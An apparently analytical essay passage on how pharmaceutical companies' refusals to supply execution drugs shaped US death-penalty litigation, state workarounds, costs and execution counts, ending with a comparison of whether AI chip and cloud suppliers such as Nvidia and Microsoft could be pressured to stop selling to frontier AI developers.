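A different federal court did rule on supply, making the drugs scarcer. In *Cook v. FDA* (2013), the appeals court in Washington held that the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines, had to block imports of execution drugs that fell short of its standards. The Supreme Court had allowed the agency in 1985 to leave the states' use of execution drugs alone, but the appeals court found that the law on imports gave the agency less freedom. *"Groundhog Day" indeed* (Denno, 2015) reports that, as a result, the agency told Nebraska in May 2015 that it could not import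 thiopental from India, for which the state had already paid $54,400.

### Who should bear the cost of the shortage

Alito made his remark about guerrilla warfare at the oral argument in *Glossip*, when he asked whether judges should tolerate it. Justice Antonin Scalia blamed abolitionists for putting pressure on the manufacturers. Blame was not formally part of the test, which depends on whether a drug is available, not why, but it is a theme throughout the opinion. Alito reasoned that if no acceptable drug was available and states could not return to older methods, the death penalty would effectively end. The Court had repeatedly upheld the death penalty, and he declined to overrule those decisions indirectly.

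Sotomayor rejected the premise that a constitutional punishment must have a constitutional means. "Nothing compels a State to perform an execution," she wrote. She argued that the Eighth Amendment bans cruel methods outright, and that a torturous method does not become acceptable because a state has run out of others. She also read *Baze* more narrowly than the majority did. In her reading, the Kentucky prisoners had to identify a better method because their claim rested on a comparison, and that requirement did not extend to prisoners who say a method is intolerable in itself. She argued that a method with a 99% chance of causing lingering agony would be unconstitutional whether or not the state had another.

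Sotomayor thought it odd to punish prisoners for drug companies' decisions. She wanted judges to look harder at the replacement drugs because states were choosing them in a hurry. She said the majority's rule would permit burning at the stake if a prisoner could not name an available alternative. Alito called this "outlandish rhetoric" and said it was untrue.

Scheidegger suggests a way to reconcile them. He thinks a prisoner has to name an alternative when challenging a method as too risky, but not when a state adopts a method intending or knowing that it will cause severe pain. The majority did not say this, and Scheidegger doubts that the Court will ever need to settle the point, because he expects no American state to adopt such a method knowingly.

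In a dissent that hardly depended on the drugs, Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, asked the Court to consider whether the death penalty itself was still constitutional. He argued that states convict innocent people, apply the punishment arbitrarily and keep prisoners waiting for decades, and that most of the country had stopped using it. If the Court had accepted his argument, the supply of drugs would no longer have mattered. Scalia's reply, which compared the debate to the film *Groundhog Day*, shows how readily some of the majority connected a dispute over one sedative with whether capital punishment would survive.

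Scheidegger welcomed the ruling as a defeat for a "war of attrition" in which opponents obstruct executions and then complain that the system is slow and expensive. He pointed out that, under the new rule, a federal court would almost never have grounds to stop all executions in a state. It could order the state to switch to another method, but only if that method was available.

Denno, a law professor, thought the majority had blamed the wrong people, and called its claims about activists "extraordinary and unsupported". She wrote that Hospira's production problems at first had nothing to do with executions, and that the Italian government was acting on its country's rejection of the death penalty. Pharmacists and doctors had their own professional reasons to avoid executions, regardless of what abolitionists did.

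She is right about how the thiopental shortage started, which Alito covers only briefly. Her objection is weaker for pentobarbital. She attributes Lundbeck's decision to public outrage in Denmark, but Reprieve's publicity had helped stir up that outrage, and Alito was right that campaigners had lobbied the company.

Goldfarb argues that the reason for the shortage was legally irrelevant to what Oklahoma proposed to do to the prisoners. She accuses the majority of presenting the shortage as a conspiracy in which abolitionists first removed the painless drugs and then complained about the painful ones. She identifies European manufacturers, a London human rights group and companies protecting their commercial interests as the people behind the refusals, and the Oklahoma prisoners were not among them.

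*The Court and the Killing State*, a law review article on Corinna Barrett Lain's 2025 book about lethal injection, argues that the Supreme Court has designed its test to avoid the facts about how execution drugs work, because its priority is to let states carry out executions. The article concedes that judges have some reason to worry about lawsuits whose real purpose is delay, but objects that the Court has rewritten the law with only that worry in mind.

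### Alternatives that need no drug maker

*Bucklew v. Precythe* (2019) confirmed the test and made it harder to meet in some ways. Russell Bucklew, a Missouri prisoner, had a rare disease that caused blood-filled tumours in his throat. He argued that he might choke on his own blood during a pentobarbital injection, and proposed nitrogen gas, which kills by displacing oxygen. The Court rejected his claim 5–4. It held that even a prisoner whose objection rests on his own medical condition must name an alternative, and that Bucklew had not explained in enough detail how Missouri would carry out a nitrogen execution.

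The Court added that a state may reject an alternative method for a "legitimate penological reason", meaning a sound reason related to how it carries out punishment. One such reason is that the method is untried. No state had used nitrogen at the time, and Missouri did not have to be the first. The majority also stressed that the Constitution does not guarantee a painless death, though it forbids pain well beyond what a death sentence requires.

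*Bucklew* did, however, help prisoners in one respect. They could now propose a method that their own state's law did not authorise, provided that the state could readily use it, so they no longer had to choose among drugs that manufacturers were withholding. Sotomayor had predicted in *Glossip* that prisoners would start asking for the firing squad, and in *Nance v. Ward* (2022) the Court let a Georgia prisoner pursue that request in a civil rights suit.

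The justices continued to disagree about how much a prisoner must prove. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented when the Court declined to hear Alabama's appeal in a case brought by Kenneth Smith, who had proposed execution by nitrogen. Courthouse News reported that Thomas cited *Nance* for the rule that a prisoner must give the state "a veritable blueprint" for the execution. He also recalled a 2019 case in which justices had objected to making a state prove that a method was unavailable, because they feared this would discourage states from approving humane methods. Alabama executed Smith in January 2024, its first execution with nitrogen.

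Alabama's use of nitrogen led to the most important recent decision. Jeffery Lee, convicted of two murders in 1998, challenged lethal injection in 2017 but dropped that claim the next year by choosing nitrogen, which the state had just authorised. In 2025 he sued over the nitrogen protocol and proposed the firing squad instead.

The *Appendix to Emergency Application* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) reproduces the rulings that followed. After the country's first trial on nitrogen executions, Judge Emily Marks ruled for the state on 28 May 2026 because she found that the suffering the gas caused was not severe enough to rule otherwise. On 8 June the federal appeals court reversed her decision, holding that one to three minutes of severe "air hunger", a desperate need to breathe, amounted to a substantial risk of serious harm.

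Marks then compared nitrogen with the firing squad. Lee's medical expert testified that a prisoner shot in the heart would lose consciousness within three to five seconds, before the brain could register pain. Marks excluded the opinion of the state's expert, who had written that the pain would last eight to ten seconds but could not name a supporting study. She acknowledged that her finding of a painless death by shooting was "not intuitive".

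Alabama objected that it might have trouble getting supplies for a firing squad, as states had with injection drugs. Marks acknowledged that courts had accepted supply problems as a legitimate reason for a state to abandon a method that depended on outside companies. The appeals court had remarked in 2019 that nitrogen raised no such supply problem. Under the test, a shortage can therefore help a state both by making a drug unavailable as an alternative and by justifying a switch to another method. But Alabama offered no evidence that anyone was withholding rifles, ammunition or sandbags, and it conceded that it could buy guns. Marks also noted that the state had cited an April 2026 Justice Department report that suggested the firing squad as a fallback if drugs ran short.

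Lee had asked the judge to forbid every method except the firing squad. She barred Alabama only from executing him with nitrogen, because he had not challenged lethal injection or the electric chair in this case.

The Supreme Court declined to lift her order on 11 June, the day set for the execution. The vote was 6–3, and the majority gave no reasons (Chandler, 2026, *Supreme Court nixes Alabama request for nitrogen execution*). The New Republic's *The Supreme Court Hands a Surprising Death-Penalty Defeat to Alabama* described Lee's case as apparently the first successful constitutional challenge to a specific execution method since 1791.

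The Supreme Court did not itself rule that nitrogen is unconstitutional. In October 2025 it had refused to stop Alabama from executing Anthony Boyd with the gas, over the dissent of its three liberal justices. Bloomberg Law's *Alabama Fails in Supreme Court's Newest Emergency Docket Test* (2026) noted that the state could still appeal Marks's decision. Another federal appeals court had rejected a challenge to Louisiana's nitrogen protocol in 2025, based on evidence that the gas was painless while a firing squad would cause pain.

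The day after Lee's reprieve, Alabama asked its own supreme court for permission to execute him by injection. Associated Press' *Alabama seeks to execute man by lethal injection* (2026) quotes the state's lawyers, who said the order covered only nitrogen. Chandler's *Alabama carries out execution of Jeffery Lee for 1998 double murder* (2026) reports that the state killed Lee on 17 September, 98 days after the reprieve. Lee had proved that nitrogen was unconstitutionally cruel by naming an alternative that no drug maker could withhold, but the state executed him by injection, which drug makers had spent fifteen years trying to keep their products out of.

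### When the companies sued

Companies seldom sued states. When they did, they relied mainly on ordinary commercial law and did not argue that executions were unconstitutional. They said prisons had obtained the drugs by deception or through unauthorised sellers, and that using them to kill would damage the companies' reputations. Three suits in 2017 and 2018 tested whether a company could enforce its restrictions after its drug had reached a prison.

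The wholesaler McKesson filed the first lawsuit, in Arkansas, over the Pfizer paralytic. McKesson said the prison department had disguised the purchase, then kept the drug after McKesson refunded the price and asked for it back. Arkansas had scheduled eight executions in eleven days, before its midazolam expired at the end of April 2017.

On 14 April a county judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the state from using the paralytic. The same day he joined a demonstration against the death penalty outside the governor's mansion. The Arkansas Supreme Court threw out his order and removed him from death penalty cases. McKesson sued again, and on 19 April a second judge, Alice Gray, also ruled for the company. The state supreme court suspended her order the next day. Arkansas executed Ledell Lee shortly before midnight on 20 April and three more men over the following week. Court rulings unrelated to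 McKesson's claim spared the remaining four.

Alvogen had more success in Nevada. The state planned to execute Scott Dozier on 11 July 2018 with a new combination of drugs that included Alvogen's midazolam. The company sued the day before, saying officials had ignored its objections and hidden their purpose when they ordered the drug through a wholesaler, which delivered it to Las Vegas and not to the prison where the execution was planned. The state's lawyers answered that Nevada had bought the drug in the normal way from its usual supplier.

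A few hours before Dozier's execution was due, Judge Elizabeth Gonzalez barred Nevada from using the midazolam, and the state called off the execution. In September she extended the ban while the case continued. Nevada appealed, but Dozier killed himself in January 2019.

Fresenius Kabi sued Nebraska the month after Alvogen's first victory. Nebraska planned to execute Carey Dean Moore on 14 August 2018 with four drugs, and the company believed it had made at least one of them, the potassium chloride. It said it took no position on capital punishment but did not sell its products for use in executions. Richard Kopf, a federal trial judge, refused to stop the execution. He gave great weight to the state's interest in carrying out a lawful sentence and to a 2016 referendum in which Nebraskans voted to restore the death penalty. The state's potassium chloride was about to expire, so even a short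 delay might have prevented the execution altogether. The federal appeals court upheld his decision, and Nebraska executed Moore on the planned date.

One of the three suits therefore stopped an execution. The cases do not establish a rule, because different courts decided them quickly, under different state laws and on different evidence about how the prison had got the drug. Gonzalez thought Alvogen could probably show that Nevada had bought its midazolam in bad faith. Kopf was more concerned about letting a private company block a sentence that the voters supported.

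Dozier had asked Nevada to go ahead with the execution that Alvogen stopped, and Moore no longer wanted his lawyers to resist his execution in Nebraska. Alvogen and Fresenius Kabi were therefore pursuing their own interests, which makes it harder to see their suits as a continuation of the prisoners' litigation.

A lawsuit is a poor substitute for controlling distribution because the company must first discover that a prison has its drug, and it may learn this only days before the execution. Nebraska would not name its supplier, so Fresenius Kabi had to infer that the state's potassium chloride was its own. A state that hides the names of both the manufacturer and the seller can leave a company unable to tell whether it has grounds to sue.

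## How states replaced the drugs and what the refusals changed

States that lost an execution drug usually looked for alternatives rather than wait for it to become available again. They tried other drugs and smaller sellers, passed laws to keep those sellers' identities secret, and authorised execution methods that don't require drugs. Even so, some states went more than a decade without an execution.

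### Switching to another drug

Changing the protocol was usually the quickest response to a shortage. Pentobarbital was the most successful replacement for thiopental. By July 2019, 14 states had used it in more than 200 executions, according to the Department of Justice's *Restoring and Strengthening the Federal Death Penalty* (2026). Lundbeck's controls kept its own pentobarbital away from prisons, but states found other producers.

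Midazolam had a worse record. In July 2014 Arizona took almost two hours to kill Joseph Wood with midazolam and hydromorphone, an opioid. Staff gave him 15 doses of the mixture, although the state had expected one to be enough. Florida replaced midazolam with the anaesthetic etomidate in 2017, and Nebraska killed Carey Dean Moore in 2018 with a four-drug combination that included the opioid fentanyl. No state had used etomidate or fentanyl in an execution before.

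Requiring more drugs gives suppliers more opportunities to stop an execution, while a state that uses only pentobarbital needs just one willing seller. The Department of Justice report notes that access problems get worse when a protocol requires several drugs, and that Nebraska had trouble obtaining its drugs again after it executed Moore.

### Imports

Foreign sellers supplied several states during the first thiopental shortage, but federal law cut off most of that supply. The 2013 ruling in *Cook v. FDA* required the Food and Drug Administration to stop unapproved thiopental at the border. Some states ordered it anyway. In July 2015 federal officers at Phoenix airport seized a shipment from India for which Arizona had paid nearly $27,000. Officers in Houston stopped another 1,000 vials on their way to the Texas prison system. The FDA formally refused entry to both shipments in April 2017.

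Two years later, Justice Department lawyers concluded that the FDA had no authority over drugs intended for executions. Their opinion could not by itself cancel the court order that had led to the seizures. Imports were probably the states' least successful workaround. Sellers in India were willing to supply the drugs, but drug regulation was the obstacle.

### Compounding pharmacies and a chemical company

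American pharmacies were easier for states to use. According to CREW, a Washington watchdog group that requested federal records on pentobarbital, states turned to compounding pharmacies because the manufacturer licensed to sell the drug made its distributors promise not to supply executions. South Dakota used compounded pentobarbital in 2012, Texas and Missouri in 2013, and Georgia in 2014.

A compounding pharmacy buys the active ingredient, dissolves it, sterilises the solution and fills the vials. The finished product has no federal approval, so its strength and purity depend heavily on the pharmacy. Compounded drugs also tend to expire sooner. Georgia postponed an execution in March 2015 because its pentobarbital looked cloudy. According to a news report carried by Newswav, Texas prisoners tried and failed in 2023 to stop the state from using drugs that they said had expired, and officials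 insisted that the supply was safe.

Some pharmacies backed out once the public knew their names. In October 2013 a pharmacy near Houston asked Texas to return pentobarbital it had just sold to the state, citing hate mail and calls from reporters. Texas refused. In 2015 the American Pharmacists Association discouraged its members from supplying executions. But a state needs only one willing pharmacy, and the sales can matter a great deal to a small business. In that respect a compounding pharmacy is more like Dream Pharma, the one-man British wholesaler, than Lundbeck or Pfizer.

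Compounding pharmacies still need a supplier for the active ingredient. The federal government had secured a supply of pentobarbital by 2019 and used it in 13 executions between July 2020 and January 2021. Journalists later traced the ingredient to Absolute Standards, a small Connecticut company that makes reference samples for checking laboratory instruments and is not an established drug manufacturer. In 2024, after a television programme publicised the allegation, the company told two Connecticut legislators that it had stopped making pentobarbital in December 2020 and would not resume.

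The Department of Justice complains that members of Congress and journalists exposed companies in the federal supply chain. It says its own review in January 2025 confirmed that these companies were sources, but the passage does not name Absolute Standards. It also describes campaigns against ingredient makers, compounding pharmacies and the laboratories that test the drugs. So campaigners had moved further up the supply chain, as states had moved to less visible suppliers.

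### Secrecy laws

Reprieve's campaign against Lundbeck depended on knowing that Lundbeck made the drug. Secrecy laws hide this kind of information. *This State Is Spending More on Lethal Injections* (Blau, 2026) reports that more than a dozen states have made it illegal to disclose the names of people involved in lethal injections. Georgia defends its law as protection against harassment by opponents of the death penalty. Blau had to sue the state for records about its execution contractors, and obtained some after a three-judge panel ruled in his favour.

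South Carolina is the best evidence that secrecy laws bring suppliers back. The state executed nobody between 2011 and 2024, and its officials said they could not buy the drugs. It passed a secrecy law in May 2023 and announced that September that it had obtained pentobarbital, after more than 1,300 contacts in its search. Executions resumed a year later. At least one supplier was apparently willing to sell the drug if its identity stayed secret.

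Secrecy also protects suppliers from scrutiny of their work. Rahman reports that Jeffrey Weisheit's lawyers identified the apparent source of Indiana's pentobarbital, a pharmacy called Pharmaneek, only because officials had not properly blacked out an invoice. The pharmacy was facing a disciplinary hearing, and the lawyers said inspectors had found unlabelled bottles, expired drugs on the shelves and gaps in the temperature records. Indiana would not confirm the seller, and the state's supreme court voted three to two against delaying the execution.

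These laws may also make the test in *Glossip* harder to meet. A prisoner who proposes pentobarbital as an alternative has to show that the state could get it, but the laws keep other states' suppliers secret.

### Methods that need no drug

States have also prepared for the drugs running out altogether. Of the 27 states that authorise the death penalty, 13 allow only lethal injection, according to the Department of Justice report. The others allow at least one alternative, though some do so only for older cases or if injection becomes unavailable or unconstitutional. In Mississippi, officials may use nitrogen if they cannot use injection, then the electric chair, then a firing squad.

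From January 2024 to the end of 2025, Alabama used nitrogen to execute seven people and Louisiana used it to execute one, ending Louisiana's 15-year pause in executions. Three large industrial gas suppliers said they would not allow their nitrogen to be used in executions, but their refusals did not stop Alabama. Nitrogen makes up most of the air, many companies separate and sell it, and a buyer does not need a pharmacist. The legal challenge that blocked the gas in Jeffery Lee's case has so far been a bigger obstacle than the suppliers' refusals.

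Five states allow firing squads, part of a wider turn to other methods that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) links partly to the drug companies' objections. South Carolina shot three prisoners in 2025. Idaho made the firing squad its primary method in July 2026, according to *Christa Pike's failed execution puts lethal injection in focus* (Scribner, 2026). In Tennessee, where prisoners whose crimes predate 1999 can choose electrocution, five died in the electric chair rather than accept the three-drug injection with midazolam, the Nashville radio station WPLN reported.

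Most states still prefer lethal injection, which accounts for about 89% of the 1,683 executions since 1976. States whose laws allow another method often continue to pay high prices for the drugs.

### Federal help since January 2025

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14164, *Restoring the Death Penalty and Protecting Public Safety* (2025), on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order directs the attorney general to take "all necessary and lawful action" to ensure that every state with capital punishment has enough drugs for lethal injection.

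Attorney General Pamela Bondi passed the task to the federal prison service in a 5 February memo, *Reviving the Federal Death Penalty and Lifting the Moratorium on Federal Executions* (Department of Justice, 2025). She told it to work with each of these states so that they had "sufficient supplies and resources". Neither the order nor the memo names a source of drugs or requires a manufacturer to sell them.

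In its report of 24 April 2026, the department blamed a public campaign against suppliers for endangering lethal injection. It recommended that the prison service add firing squads, electrocution and gas to its protocol so that executions could continue if a particular drug was unavailable. The same day, the department ordered the service to bring back the pentobarbital protocol and to add methods such as the firing squad, according to its press release, *The Justice Department Takes Actions to Strengthen the Federal Death Penalty*.

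That order is complicated to carry out because federal law ties the method of execution to a state's law. The federal execution chamber is in Indiana, which allows only injection, and the department has applied Indiana's law to prisoners sentenced in states without the death penalty. The report therefore calls on the prison service to study a second execution site in a state that permits other methods. The Death Penalty Information Center pointed out that, at the time of these measures, the federal government had not executed anyone since January 2021, although Bondi had lifted the moratorium more than a year earlier.

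### The price of getting around a refusal

Indiana's latest purchase shows unusually clearly how much a refusal adds to the price. In late October 2026 the state paid $275,000 for six 50-millilitre vials of pentobarbital. Weisheit's lawyers say the same drugs would cost a hospital $9,000.

On those figures, Indiana paid about $45,800 a vial, roughly 30 times the $1,500 a hospital would pay. The state has confirmed what it paid, but the hospital price comes from lawyers who were trying to stop the execution. If the true hospital price were twice their figure, Indiana would still have paid about 15 times as much as a hospital.

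Some of the difference may reflect the cost of making a small batch, but most of it is probably what the seller charges for risking its reputation and perhaps its licence. Secrecy may raise the price further, since a state that cannot openly ask for bids has little way to find a cheaper seller.

Governor Mike Braun confirmed that Indiana had already spent $1.175 million on four doses, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Braun clarifies Indiana acquisition of execution drugs; reveals more than $1M spent*. Two of them, worth $600,000, expired before the state could use them. If each of the other two was used for one execution, the drugs cost nearly $590,000 per execution.

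Tennessee has spent nearly $1.2 million on execution drugs since January 2023, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Newly Obtained Records Reveal Tennessee Spent $1.2 Million for Lethal Injection Drugs* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Tennessean. The newspaper had earlier obtained records showing less than $600,000 in spending from 2017 to 2025. If the two totals cover the same kinds of purchases, the state spent at least half of the $1.2 million after the earlier count.

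Arizona paid less per vial than Indiana. It spent $1.5 million on 1,000 vials in 2020, or $1,500 each, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. That matches the hospital price that lawyers cited in Indiana, though the vials may not have held the same amount. Buying in bulk seems to have lowered the price, but Arizona had to commit far more money at once.

States also pay more for the people who help carry out executions. Blau found that Georgia has paid at least one contractor over $1.1 million for its lethal injections since the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, and carried out one execution in that time. Oklahoma's payment to a doctor rose from $300 to $15,000 per execution. The drug makers' refusals explain only part of this, because medical ethics rules against taking part in executions would make doctors scarce even if the drugs were cheap.

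These sums are very high for a sedative but small next to the other costs of capital punishment. The Department of Justice puts the cost of the government's expert witnesses in a federal capital case at $250,000 to $350,000, about what Indiana paid for its six vials. A state that has spent twenty years defending a death sentence in court is unlikely to abandon it over the price of the drug. But because the drugs expire, the mark-up may well influence how many executions a state schedules and how close together.

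### Executions from 2009 to 2026

The Death Penalty Information Center's counts show a long fall in executions and then a sharp rise.

| Year | Executions | Year | Executions | Year | Executions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 52 | 2015 | 28 | 2021 | 11 |
| 2010 | 46 | 2016 | 20 | 2022 | 18 |
| 2011 | 43 | 2017 | 23 | 2023 | 24 |
| 2012 | 43 | 2018 | 25 | 2024 | 25 |
| 2013 | 39 | 2019 | 22 | 2025 | 47 |
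| 2014 | 35 | 2020 | 17 | 2026 (to about 1 October) | about 29 |

The figure for 2026 is the 1,683 that Scribner reported on 1 October minus the centre's total of 1,654 at the end of 2025.

Executions fell by more than 60% between 2009 and 2016, the years in which most manufacturers imposed their controls, but the decline had begun much earlier. Executions had already fallen from 98 in 1999 to 52 in 2009, when prisons could still buy thiopental. Juries were also sentencing fewer people to death, from about 300 a year in the late 1990s to fewer than 50 in 2015. Several states, including Illinois, Connecticut and Maryland, abolished the death penalty during the shortages, and governors elsewhere suspended executions.

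Texas always had a barbiturate, first thiopental and then, from early 2011, pentobarbital, so a lack of drugs cannot explain why its executions fell from 24 in 2009 to seven in 2016. That drop of 17 is more than half of the national fall of 32 over the same period. The refusals probably reduced executions in the remaining states, but the national totals exaggerate the effect.

Later figures also reflect other events. Covid-19 disrupted executions in 2020 and 2021, and the federal government carried out 13 of the 28 that took place in those two years.

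Executions rose to 47 in 2025 mainly because Florida's governor signed many more death warrants. Florida went from one execution to 19, which accounts for 18 of the 22 additional executions that year, and it used the same etomidate protocol it had adopted in 2017. New drug supplies and new methods contributed less. South Carolina, Indiana and Louisiana, which had each gone more than a decade without an execution before resuming in 2024 or 2025, together carried out eight of the 47.

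### Where executions stopped anyway

Berger, the law professor, describes a stalemate in which the Supreme Court lets states use almost any injection protocol, but many states that want to execute people lack the drugs, staff or competence to do it. He argues that drug companies, foreign governments, investors and doctors have restricted lethal injection more than judges have.

Oklahoma is an extreme case. It won *Glossip* in June 2015 and then executed nobody for more than six years. That autumn, shortly before Richard Glossip was due to die, officials discovered that their supplier had sent potassium acetate instead of potassium chloride. The state had already used the wrong chemical to execute Charles Warner in January. Oklahoma stopped executions to investigate, and in 2018 officials said they would develop a nitrogen method because they could not find drugs. They eventually bought more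 midazolam and resumed executions in October 2021.

A federal appeals court approved Ohio's midazolam protocol in 2017, but the state has not executed anyone since July 2018. Governor Mike DeWine has repeatedly postponed executions, saying that drug companies might stop selling the state medicines for its patients, including people in state hospitals, if Ohio used their products to kill. Arkansas rushed to use its expiring midazolam in April 2017 and has not executed anyone since, partly because it has struggled to get drugs, according to a report carried by Newswav.

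Berger's account fits the period up to about 2020 very well, but several of the stalemates have ended since then. South Carolina passed a secrecy law, Indiana spent money on drugs, and Louisiana switched to nitrogen. A refusal by suppliers seems able to halt executions in a state for ten or fifteen years if officials are hesitant or disorganised. Where the governor and legislature are determined, it has mostly caused delay, though a prisoner may die of natural causes or win an appeal during a delay that long.

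### Harm to patients

Most American hospitals had replaced thiopental before Hospira stopped making it, but the American Society of Anesthesiologists still called the drug medically necessary in January 2011. Its members used it for some patients who were elderly, pregnant or had heart or brain conditions, because the side effects of the alternatives could be dangerous for them. No one appears to have counted how many patients were harmed by the loss of the drug. The loss was unnecessary in one sense, since Lundbeck restricted a similar drug six months later without taking it from hospitals.

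A much larger loss seemed possible in 2013, when Missouri planned to execute a prisoner with propofol. American hospitals used the drug constantly and got most of it from Europe, and anaesthetists feared that the EU would restrict exports if the execution went ahead. Governor Jay Nixon called it off that October. Missouri switched to compounded pentobarbital and executed another prisoner with it the following month. The risk to patients stopped Missouri from using propofol but delayed its executions by only a few weeks.

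### Harm to prisoners

Prisoners suffered when states tried weaker drugs and less reliable suppliers. The deaths of Dennis McGuire, Clayton Lockett and Joseph Wood in 2014 all involved midazolam, which their states would probably not have used if they could have bought a barbiturate. State officials, not campaigners, chose midazolam, and they could have declined to use it. But by then Reprieve and the manufacturers could foresee that at least some states would respond to a refusal by using a worse drug.

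Lethal injections were also botched before the drug shortages. Scribner cites a Death Penalty Information Center count in which 75 of 1,054 lethal injections up to 2010, about 7%, were botched, the highest rate of any method. Nearly all of those took place when prisons could still buy thiopental from its manufacturer. Failed attempts to find a vein cause suffering whichever drug is used.

Even pentobarbital, which prisoners' lawyers used to recommend, has no official approval for executions. The Food and Drug Administration has never reviewed high doses meant to cause death, WPLN reported. In January 2025, Attorney General Merrick Garland withdrew the federal pentobarbital protocol after the Biden administration's review found too much uncertainty about whether the drug causes unnecessary suffering. In a 2026 report, the Justice Department rejected that conclusion and accused Garland's officials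 of relying mainly on experts who oppose the death penalty. It also accused prisoners of opportunism for requesting pentobarbital when states used something else, then attacking it once states adopted it.

### Christa Pike

According to Axios' *Executions to resume in Tennessee for first time since 2020* (2025), Governor Bill Lee suspended executions in 2022, and an investigation found that the state had been using drugs it had not properly tested. New managers rewrote the protocol to use only pentobarbital, and the Tennessee Department of Correction's *TDOC Completes Lethal Injection Protocol Review* (2024) announced the change in December 2024. Executions resumed in May 2025. In May 2026, lawyers for the prisoner Tony Carruthers complained that the state would not assure them that the drugs for his execution had not expired, although it had given that assurance in an earlier case.

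On the night of 30 September 2026, Tennessee tried to execute Christa Pike, who was convicted three decades earlier of killing a classmate. Staff gave her two doses of pentobarbital, but she was still alive and snoring loudly, according to *Christa Pike survived an execution. What went wrong?* (Andone and Levenson, 2026). She went to hospital and later returned to prison. *Tennessee Reviews Lethal Injection Process After Botched Execution* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reports that Pike is the first person in the modern era of the American death penalty to receive lethal injection drugs and survive. Other prisoners had survived attempts in which staff could not insert a needle.

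Lee halted executions for the rest of the year and ordered an outside review. Her lawyer called the attempt torture.

In early November the public still did not know why Pike survived. An execution dose is many times a medical dose, so two full doses in the bloodstream should have killed her. Presumably either the drug was too weak or much of it never reached her bloodstream. A pharmacy could have made the drug badly, it could have deteriorated in storage, or staff could have measured it wrongly. The intravenous line could also have leaked into the surrounding tissue, as it did in Lockett's case.

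The explanation affects how the drug makers' refusal should be judged. A leaking IV line would have failed with Lundbeck's pentobarbital too. If the drug was weak or badly made, that would suggest the problem came from the trade in unapproved pentobarbital that grew up after the manufacturers withdrew, and from the officials who chose to buy from it.

Chemical tests on any remaining pentobarbital could help settle this. Pike's lawyers sued, and a judge ordered the state to preserve the evidence. Tennessee then asked the court to keep the lawyers from examining the drug, arguing that access would reveal the supplier and break the state's secrecy law, according to CBS News' *Tennessee moves to prevent Christa Pike's attorneys from examining drug* (2026). The state has an interest in keeping a seller it might not be able to replace, but Pike is still under sentence of death and has her own interest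 in knowing what the state injected into her.

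## Why chip and cloud companies have different reasons to sell

Lundbeck could refuse to supply American prisons at almost no cost, because the drug it restricted brought in less than 1% of its sales. An AI chip maker that stopped selling to frontier developers would lose some of its most important customers, so campaigners would find it much harder to persuade.

### The price of saying no

A supplier that refuses a buyer loses the profit on the sale. It also loses some of the buyer's goodwill, meaning later business that the buyer might otherwise have given it. In return, it avoids damage to its reputation, legal costs, and trouble with its own staff, such as protests and resignations. A company that cared only about money would refuse when

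R + L + S > P + G

R, L and S are the reputational, legal and staff costs of selling, P is the lost profit, and G is the lost goodwill. Executives' own dislike of a particular use also belongs on the left, though it is hard to value in money.

For a maker of execution drugs, P is tiny. Jeffrey Weisheit's lawyers put the hospital price of Indiana's six vials of pentobarbital at $9,000. If each of the 98 executions in 1999 had used that much, American prisons would have spent about $880,000 on the drug that year, and the manufacturer's profit would have been smaller. G was also close to zero for Lundbeck, since its main customers were hospitals and many doctors wanted it to refuse. Bad press in Denmark and a pension fund's sale of its Lundbeck shares could easily outweigh P and G together.

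Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of it, or 93%. The company's gross margin was 74.8%, so it kept about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying the direct costs of what it sold.

Not all of those chips go to frontier AI. secwatch.observer's summary of Nvidia's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), divides the data centre revenue into $60.1 billion from hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses. Frontier developers' demand comes from both groups, so any estimate of P needs an assumption. If these developers account for only a tenth of data centre revenue, which is probably much too low, refusing them would cost Nvidia about $43 billion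 a year in sales and, at its current margin, $32 billion in gross profit.

Those lost sales would be nearly 50,000 times what the prisons would have spent on pentobarbital. Nvidia is far bigger than Lundbeck, but it would also give up a much larger share of its revenue, about 9%.

G is large too. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that the number of developers who write software for Nvidia's chips matters most to the company. A frontier developer that Nvidia turned away would have to rewrite its software for a rival's chips, and might never come back.

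While the chip shortage lasts, though, Nvidia would lose little by refusing a single developer, say one with an especially bad safety record. Huang said that Nvidia cannot meet demand and serves customers roughly in the order in which they place firm orders, rather than selling to the highest bidder, so the chips would go to the next customer in the queue. Refusing all frontier developers would cost Nvidia more, because their orders cause much of the shortage. Nvidia has also prepared for more growth, recently increasing its supply commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion.

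Nvidia currently faces more legal risk from selling to buyers the government has forbidden than from selling to American developers. The Justice Department is criminally investigating possible export control violations involving Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, according to *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026). Congress is looking into the suspected diversion of Nvidia's advanced chips to China. These investigations give the company a reason to check who its foreign customers are, but no reason to stop supplying OpenAI.

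### Suppliers that own part of their customers

A cloud company can depend on one AI developer for a substantial share of its revenue. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion between July and September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's $92.3 billion revenue, according to *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) from the German technology site dasTECHNO.

OpenAI's share of the revenue that Microsoft has under contract is probably much larger. Scott (2026), in *Microsoft's (NASDAQ: MSFT) $677 Billion Backlog Signals AI Ambition*, reported in November that customers had committed to pay Microsoft $677 billion that it had not yet counted as revenue. A year earlier the figure was $392 billion, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. That earlier figure did not include OpenAI's commitment to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, because the deal was too recent (Directions on Microsoft,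 2025). The commitment would account for most of the $285 billion increase. OpenAI has spent some of the money since, but it also had earlier commitments, so it probably owes roughly a third of the $677 billion.

Microsoft has also borrowed and built because it expects this money. It spent $45.2 billion on data centres and other capital projects in the latest quarter, and by September it had signed about $365 billion of data centre leases that had not yet begun. It would still owe rent on those leases if it cut off OpenAI. Other customers might take over the space while compute is scarce, but they seem unlikely to replace a third of the backlog quickly.

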